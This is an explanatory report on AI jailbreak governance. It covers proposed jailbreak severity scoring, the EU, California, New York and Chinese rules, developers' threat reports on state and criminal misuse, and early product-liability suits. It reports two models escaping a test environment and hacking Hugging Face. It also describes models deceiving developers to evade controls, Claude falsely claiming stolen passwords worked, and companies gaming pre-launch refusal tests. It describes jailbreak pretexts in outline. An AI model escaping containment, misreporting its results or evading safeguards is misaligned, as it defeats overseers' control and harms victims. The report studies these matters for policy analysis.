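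Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed that the government score jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on several companies' models and judge their severity on four axes. Three of the axes roughly correspond to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the technique works on, how dangerous the results are, and how easily others can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long autonomous tasks. Measuring depth would help with Resilient Cyber's concern, because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task can do more damage when the model can act by itself.

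Testing each jailbreak on several models would also have answered the central question in June. Anthropic had to make that comparison itself after the government had acted.

Since July the industry has done most of the visible work on common standards. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Anthropic's idea has thus spread beyond the company and its Glasswing partners. FAR AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences developers already use in their products. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's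 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The government's side looks weaker. Pre-release review depends on companies volunteering and on the government having testers the companies trust, and by November the centre that had tested Fable 5's safeguards still had no permanent leader. The industry's standards may help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but they don't commit the Commerce Department to any procedure when it receives the next report.

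## Binding rules in the European Union, American states and China

The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 was sudden and set no standard for other developers. Laws work more slowly, but companies know in advance what is required of them. The European Union (EU), several American states and China have all passed binding rules for AI developers, and these rules encourage quite different kinds of work.

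| Law | What the developer must do | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Attack its most capable models, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators; the European Commission can also run tests | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
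| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
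| China | Pass a content test and register before launching to the public | The developer or a hired assessor, then the internet regulator | No launch; after launch, an order to fix or suspend the service |

### The European duty to attack one's own models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The most demanding rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU.

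The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, because regulators can measure computation more easily than risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold. President Biden's revoked order used a threshold ten times as high, as do the state laws in California and New York. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would therefore be subject to the full European duties but not to the American ones.

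The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, which is essentially red-teaming, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that finds a serious universal jailbreak therefore can't just document it and take no further action, a possibility that the White House commitments of 2023 had left open.

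Article 55 doesn't specify how hard testers must try to break a model or how often they may succeed, and it doesn't require testers from outside the company. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows either internal or independent external testing and calls for it particularly before a model first goes on the market.

The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any of its models that the article covers, but it has to show compliance in its own way.

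The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Signatories to the Code must write a safety framework covering at least four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. They must make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and hostile retraining. When they evaluate a safeguard, they must consider whether it works as planned and how far someone could circumvent or disable it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases.

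The EU text comes closer to imposing a legal duty to do jailbreak research than anything in American law, but it sets no minimum level of robustness. A developer could tell the Commission that its safeguards were robust enough because red-teamers had needed ten hours to break them, and the text provides no way to determine whether ten hours is enough.

However, the standard can rise over time. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to using at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers who claim that good classifiers are too expensive would find that claim much harder to defend once a competitor builds one that adds 1% to the cost of running its model, as Anthropic did in 2026. By contrast, the companies' own safety frameworks contain clauses that let a developer relax its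 safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers had a year to adjust to these duties before anyone could penalize violations. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the delay gave companies time to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

That year ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now demand documents, carry out its own evaluations of a model (with access to it if needed), order corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the evaluations can take place before a model's release. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine would be €600 million.

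The Commission needs capable staff to use its power to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. That is close to the size of the UK institute's technical team in 2024, so it isn't unreasonably small for testing models. But the Commission's team also has to build cases that will survive a challenge from some of the richest companies in the world.

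The EU has also amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. 高 reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. Unlike Article 55, this ban concerns everyday misuse as well as catastrophes. A company whose image generator produces such pictures after a simple jailbreak now has an obvious legal reason to fix it.

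The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The enforcement reported so far has been limited to requests for information and warnings.

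The warning was prompted by a containment failure rather than a jailbreak. In July 2026, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If the Commission's small team spends its first year on containment and incident reports, the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires may get less attention than the article's wording suggests.

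### Published frameworks in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company

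- sets capability thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model;
- uses outsiders to assess both the risks and how well the safeguards work;
- protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious incidents.

The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

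The leading developers were already doing most of this. The law itself describes published frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had adopted voluntarily. The legislature's complaint was that not all of them reported enough, and the low scores that Wang and colleagues gave most signatories of the White House commitments support it.

The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* introduces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company in the group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the lawsuit itself would probably hurt more than the penalty.

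Under SB 53, a developer is no longer the only judge of whether it has followed its own framework. It can still choose a low standard for jailbreak resistance, or lower its standard later, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law might discourage precise promises, because a company that commits to withstanding 1,000 hours of expert attack is much easier to sue than one that commits to "appropriate" safeguards.

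*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi argues that detailed rules could soon be wrong because AI changes so fast, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, the state should trust companies to design their own protections, make them disclose the evidence and give officials the power to check it. The report also acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

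### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

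The definition covers the biological scenario that Anthropic and OpenAI built their classifiers to prevent. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, much as Anthropic doesn't try to block the formula for sarin. If a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write exploits but directs the cyberattack himself, the case seems to fall outside the definition however much damage he does, because the attack has plenty of human oversight.

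The rules on incident reports are narrower still. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which counts even if nobody is hurt, is a form of misalignment in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

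California's list of incidents that developers must report does not include the discovery of a jailbreak. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 caused no known harm, so Anthropic would not have had to report it. The same applies to the universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5. A developer could know several ways to make its model help with a biological weapon and not have to report them until someone used one.

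SB 53 did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had written a broader bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In the article, Wiener says that narrowing the law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request followed a misalignment incident, and stronger rules on such incidents wouldn't necessarily make a company report jailbreaks.

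### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law does, so it has the same gap for jailbreaks.

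The Act is stricter than California's law in a few ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay to administer the law. However, the Act has no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

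The more important difference may be that New York's financial regulator can write further rules under the Act. If officials decided that the frameworks were too vague about jailbreak resistance, they could try to require more detail without going back to the legislature. They are still setting up the oversight office, which made its first full-time appointment in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office has since opened registration, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 17 November, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI unit. Besides enforcement, the unit will investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (StateScoop,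 2026).

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 at the earliest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But the auditor checks compliance with that framework, so a company that promises weak safeguards and delivers them could still pass.

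George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that companies will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so three states may in effect set the rules for the whole country. It also describes a draft bill in Congress that would turn the states' shared template into federal law and override other state rules. The White House has been hostile to state regulation, and an executive order in December 2025 raised the possibility of suing states over AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If that consensus holds, American law will require developers to write extensively about their safeguards but let them decide how strong those safeguards should be.

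### China's test before launch

China issued binding rules first. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. The rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research systems that the public can't use.

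China's rules mainly govern what chatbots tell people. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from generating content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads pornography or harmful falsehoods. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If users try to use the service illegally, the provider must warn them, restrict their access or cut them off.

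In China, a service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The provider submits its own assessment or one from a hired assessor, a provincial office reviews it, and the national regulator makes the final decision. The procedure is formally a filing but works as a licence, since a company can't launch to the general public without it. Baidu and several rivals opened their chatbots to everyone at the end of August 2023, after completing this process. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

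In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a detailed standard for providers, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and largely keeps the same approach. Both are formally recommendations, but providers can use them to see what a successful application looks like.

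An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight concern political and other banned content, such as subversion, extremism and pornography;
- nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, religion, sex or age;
- five concern business offences such as copying protected work;
- seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation;
- two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters, such as medical ones.

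None of the 31 is specifically about weapons or hacking. Under TC260-003, providers should also watch for models that could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons, or that deceive people or copy themselves, but the document includes no test for any of these.

Providers need a keyword library and three sets of test questions.

| Tool | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | None, but the provider should update it about once a week |
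| General test questions | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, on subjects such as Chinese politics, history, religion and ethnicity | At most 5% refused |

The last row is unusual because neither the European nor the American laws limit how often a model may refuse harmless questions, though customers punish companies for such refusals. The Chinese limit stops a provider from making its chatbot refuse everything that mentions politics just to pass.

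China's requirement that models respond to questions seems to work less well after testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials put batches of questions to models before approving them. Companies can easily block questions with a keyword filter, and one person in the industry told the newspaper that some had banned all questions about President Xi, because models had to respond during testing but nobody was watching once they went live.

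### What a 95% refusal rate measures

A model that refuses 95% of 500 forbidden questions passes, even though it answers 25 of them. The standard allows providers to test a random sample of at least 300 questions instead, and a model tested on 300 can answer 15 and still pass.

Those failures can be concentrated in a single risk, because the standard requires only 20 questions on each of the 17 risks. A model could refuse 480 of 500 questions, scoring 96%, but answer all 20 about one forbidden subject, so an attacker interested in that subject would succeed every time.

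Even if the failures are spread evenly, a patient user does well. Suppose each forbidden question has a 5% chance of getting an answer. A person who asks 20 of them will get at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The bigger problem is that the Chinese test's questions needn't be jailbreaks, and direct questions can reveal very little about jailbreak resistance. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 became much harder to jailbreak in late 2023 but answered direct forbidden questions as often as before. The Chinese test could have missed that improvement. It would also fail to detect the weakness of a model that refused every direct question but answered the first role-play prompt.

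TC260-003 does limit repeated attempts. The provider should suspend service to a user who enters illegal content, or plainly tries to get the model to produce it, three times in a row or five times in a day. In the example above, someone who made four attempts a day, with innocent questions in between, would still have a 76% chance of success within a week. The real chance might be higher, because only attempts that the provider detects count toward the limit, and a good jailbreak disguises the request.

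### How Chinese models withstand jailbreaks

Chinese models have done badly in jailbreak tests. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated method to attack R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. All 50 attacks succeeded, compared with 26% of those against OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% of those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That September, American government testers found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models they tested complied with 8%.

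Chinese regulation does not easily explain this, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, failed 96% of the Cisco test and GPT-4o failed 86%. DeepSeek's developers also spent far less time on these harms than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and no law in either country required them to spend more. All of these models are now out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of the gap in late 2026.

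The Cisco team ran R1 on its own computers, so any filters in DeepSeek's app didn't affect the results. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's developers rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that the risk-control system around their service made it much safer. Registration applies to services, and a provider can meet the requirements with filters that aren't included when someone downloads the model. A regulator worried about what people in China read can reasonably concentrate on the app, but many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which leaves a serious gap for harms that don't depend on a Chinese audience. For example, someone who wants help with a virus can use the weights anywhere.

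Chinese institutions have begun to pay more attention to catastrophic misuse. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that mention red-teaming. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with "yellow lines" and "red lines" that resemble capability thresholds. In accompanying tests, researchers found no model that had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. In September, TC260 published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

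These documents address the harms that the 31 risks mostly leave out. However, they are guidance and voluntary promises, while a product must pass the refusal tests to launch. A Chinese company with few engineers to spare and a pending application therefore has good reason to prioritize the keyword library.

### Which laws create work on robustness

The European rules come closest to creating demand for research on jailbreak resistance. A developer needs people who can attack its models and people who can fix the weaknesses they find, and because the rules refer to the state of the art, last year's methods may not be enough. The demand depends on how the Commission enforces the rules. Developers will hire more engineers if it jailbreaks a model itself and orders the company to fix the safeguards, but if it accepts any competently written report of adversarial tests, they will learn to write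 those reports.

The state laws mainly create work for lawyers and policy staff, but they could help robustness research indirectly. If a company has published a promise, its safeguards team can point out that breaking it is now illegal. This argument is most useful at companies that have already promised a lot, and less useful at companies with vague frameworks, which probably need better safeguards more.

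Chinese registration creates the strongest immediate incentive of the three, since a company that fails cannot sell its product to the Chinese public. The incentive is to filter keywords, write test questions and train models to decline direct requests on a fixed list of subjects. Some of this work carries over to other harms, since a company that already screens every request could add a classifier for biology fairly easily. But the standard gives companies no reason to test whether a determined person can get past the screen.

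These rules can explain little of the American developers' early work. Anthropic published its first classifier research about six months before Article 55 applied, and it released Claude Opus 4 about four months before California passed SB 53. OpenAI activated its biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, two weeks before the European duties began and more than a year before anyone could enforce them. Both companies knew that the rules were coming and had reason to prepare, but they followed their own frameworks, and American and European lawmakers borrowed heavily from those. The laws are more likely to matter for companies that had done little by then, or if a leading developer decides that its safeguards have become too expensive.

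## Developers' reports of misuse by states and criminals

California requires developers to report only a few kinds of very serious incident, which excludes most spying, fraud and propaganda carried out with chatbots. Several companies voluntarily describe such misuse in published threat reports. Microsoft and OpenAI issued an early one in February 2024, and OpenAI and Google each published at least four in 2026.

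Developers' threat reports could be a strong reason to work on safeguards because they describe real attackers rather than red-teamers, although many of those attackers never needed a jailbreak.

### How a company produces a threat report

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

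Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network that disguised the users' location, and notified government authorities and other affected AI companies. This was a month before it promised officials closer cooperation over Fable 5. The operator regained access within days. The platform's developer then changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for the change because the developer had described it as a fix for over-refusal.

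| Step | What the developer does | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds suspicious accounts through classifiers, searches of usage logs or outside tips | Learns what gets past its safeguards |
| Attribution | Compares internet addresses, habits and users' own statements with public reporting | Can link accounts that look separate |
| Bans | Closes the linked accounts | Stops the activity, at least for a while |
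| Sharing | Warns authorities, victims and other companies | Builds relationships that may bring tips in return |
| Publication | Chooses cases and describes them | Gets credit for openness and evidence for policies it favours |
| New detection rules | Adds what it learned to its classifiers and monitoring | Catches similar users sooner |

Developers need records to detect misuse. The chikungunya platform hid its users' conversations by using a service that retains no data. Anthropic now argues that developers need to retain some data to offer advanced help with biology safely, which would mean less privacy for customers who want it for legitimate reasons.

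A single conversation may reveal very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns in a user's activity rather than judging each exchange alone.

### From translation to automated hacking

Of the five groups in the February 2024 report, two had links to China and the other three had links to Iran, North Korea and Russia respectively. They mostly used OpenAI's models for research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI closed their accounts and judged that its models had given them only limited help.

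In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

The most disputed disclosure came that November, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and sorted the stolen data.

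Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator therefore accounted for roughly 1% to 14% of the time, but those minutes included the decision to break in. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a critical discovery, so the group had to check its results.

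By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting similar automation by spies, gangs and individuals:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
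- One French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's AI account.

Google's reports also cover attacks that used other companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that uses AI to alter its own behaviour while it runs. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes they developed the exploit with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented this.

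Attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. On 16 November 2026, Google attributed the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools are faster but less stealthy and leave obvious traces.

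### Propaganda and its audience

OpenAI's recent disclosures have often concerned propaganda. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and produced much of its published research themselves. The Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

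The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, these reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports are questionable evidence of the campaigns' success, because people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

Investigators often rate such campaigns from one to six on the Breakout Scale, where one means the material stayed within a single community on one platform. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a five, the first time it had given that rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic gave only a two to a campaign by a French advertising agency that had used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles.

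Two campaigns are too few to establish a rule, but Anthropic also found that most of the propaganda it discovered attracted little genuine interest, and that the widest audiences came through state radio and television. If reaching an audience is harder than writing the propaganda, a model that refused to write it would do little to hinder a state broadcaster.

### Did the attackers get past a safeguard?

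Jailbreak research helps when a safeguard would have blocked a request if the user had made it openly. It helps much less when the request looks ordinary or when the developer has chosen to allow it. The table applies this distinction to some of Anthropic's cases.

| Case | How the requests got through | Would better jailbreak resistance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | The group claimed to be doing defensive security tests, and each task looked legitimate by itself | Partly |
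| Missile developers in Yemen | The safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and got others through | Partly |
| Russian buyer of restricted goods | Each request looked like routine purchasing | Very little |
| Network of fake dating apps | The instructions looked like ordinary role-play | Very little |
| Redesign of toxins for a state research programme | The classifier allowed the work by design | No |

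Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a false pretext, in which a hacking group had Gemini act as a security expert to get help finding flaws in routers. This was an attempted jailbreak, meant to get around the model's safeguards.

The dating apps show how much harm can come from requests that look harmless. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The apps charged those users for messages and told them that everyone on the service was human. No single conversation revealed the business model, so a classifier reading one conversation at a time would have had little evidence of misuse.

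A model may refuse a harmful request without stopping the user. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but the same person had it edit status reports on other covert operations.

The best evidence that safeguards matter comes from people who changed their plans because of them. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used Claude for weeks, but only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked this work on stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to train its own model on Claude Fable 5's answers to hacking problems. It gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because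 it considered their safeguards weaker. In both cases the safeguards made the help worse or harder to get, but the users still found another model.

Anthropic says that none of the misuse in its September report involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of such copying. This is consistent with stronger safeguards, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

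### How much the reports prove

The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. The published cases therefore can't show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. Anthropic gave a better idea of the proportions when it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

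Outsiders seldom see the underlying data. Security researchers criticised the November 2025 espionage report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are technical details such as an attacker's internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A company can search its own records for these to check whether the same group attacked it, and other investigators can compare them with those of known groups. Without them, readers had to take the attribution to China largely on trust.

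In Anthropic's defence, the group relied mostly on common open-source tools, so it may have left few distinctive files, and Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and authorities directly. But publishing internet addresses would still have helped everyone else. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several cases, so other security teams can check at least part of it.

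Outside evidence supports some of the later cases. In July 2026 Microsoft independently described the method that the Russian espionage group used to steal data through hotel Wi-Fi. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved.

This kind of confirmation shows that an operation existed, but not how much AI contributed. A victim's security firm can see the break-in but usually not the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, and the developer who sees those conversations often can't tell what happened afterward. Google is better placed than most because it runs both an AI service and Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Even so, when it examined the criminals' exploit in May 2026, it had to infer AI's role from the style of the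 code, which included textbook formatting and an invented severity score.

The publishers also have a commercial interest in what they report. After describing the espionage campaign, Anthropic argues that Claude is crucial for cyber defence, and Google Threat Intelligence Group promotes Google's own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of secretly training their models on Claude's answers, a practice that directly threatens its business.

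Still, the companies disclose plenty that makes them look bad. Anthropic reported that the missile developers got past some of its safeguards and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and that the chikungunya platform kept operating despite the company's bans. Anthropic could easily have left these details out. The basic claim that states and criminals use these models seems well supported, but precise claims about autonomy or uplift deserve more doubt.

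### From reported cases to new safeguards

Anthropic links particular cases to technical work most clearly. After the extortion case in August 2025, it built a classifier for that kind of activity and added a new detection method. Anthropic says the espionage investigation prompted it to improve its cyber classifiers and start prototyping a system to detect automated attacks early. In September 2026, it reported new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, along with cases in which people had used Claude to develop rockets and drones.

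Other companies describe the connection more vaguely. Google (2026) said in February that it had disabled accounts and strengthened Gemini against misuse. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes each disrupted operation as a chance to refine the company's defences. This is plausible, but the description doesn't identify any particular change.

The evidence that reported cases affected staffing or budgets is weaker still. Anthropic has a dedicated threat intelligence team within its safeguards organisation. In another document, it mentions the espionage campaign shortly before saying that hundreds of its people work on safeguards. This is little evidence that the case led to hiring, and none of these companies has publicly tied a budget to a reported case.

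The reports, like the laws, came too late to explain why this research began, since Anthropic was already running its biological classifiers before either of its big hacking disclosures in 2025. The cases seem to have helped extend existing methods from biology to hacking and conventional weapons.

Developers' misuse reports have also led to work other than jailbreak resistance. In biology, as in hacking, a classifier can't reliably identify who is asking, and Anthropic now cites the cases it has reported to argue that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help.

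## Lawsuits and regulators over harm to users

In most lawsuits against chatbot companies, families say the product hurt a relative who was an ordinary customer, often a teenager or someone in mental distress. Developers' threat reports, by contrast, mostly describe spies, fraudsters and propagandists who used chatbots against other people.

### How a failed safeguard becomes a cost

Most of these suits treat a chatbot as a defective product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes them as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must show that the design was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that the developer was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary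 consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs usually also claim that the developer was negligent and failed to warn users.

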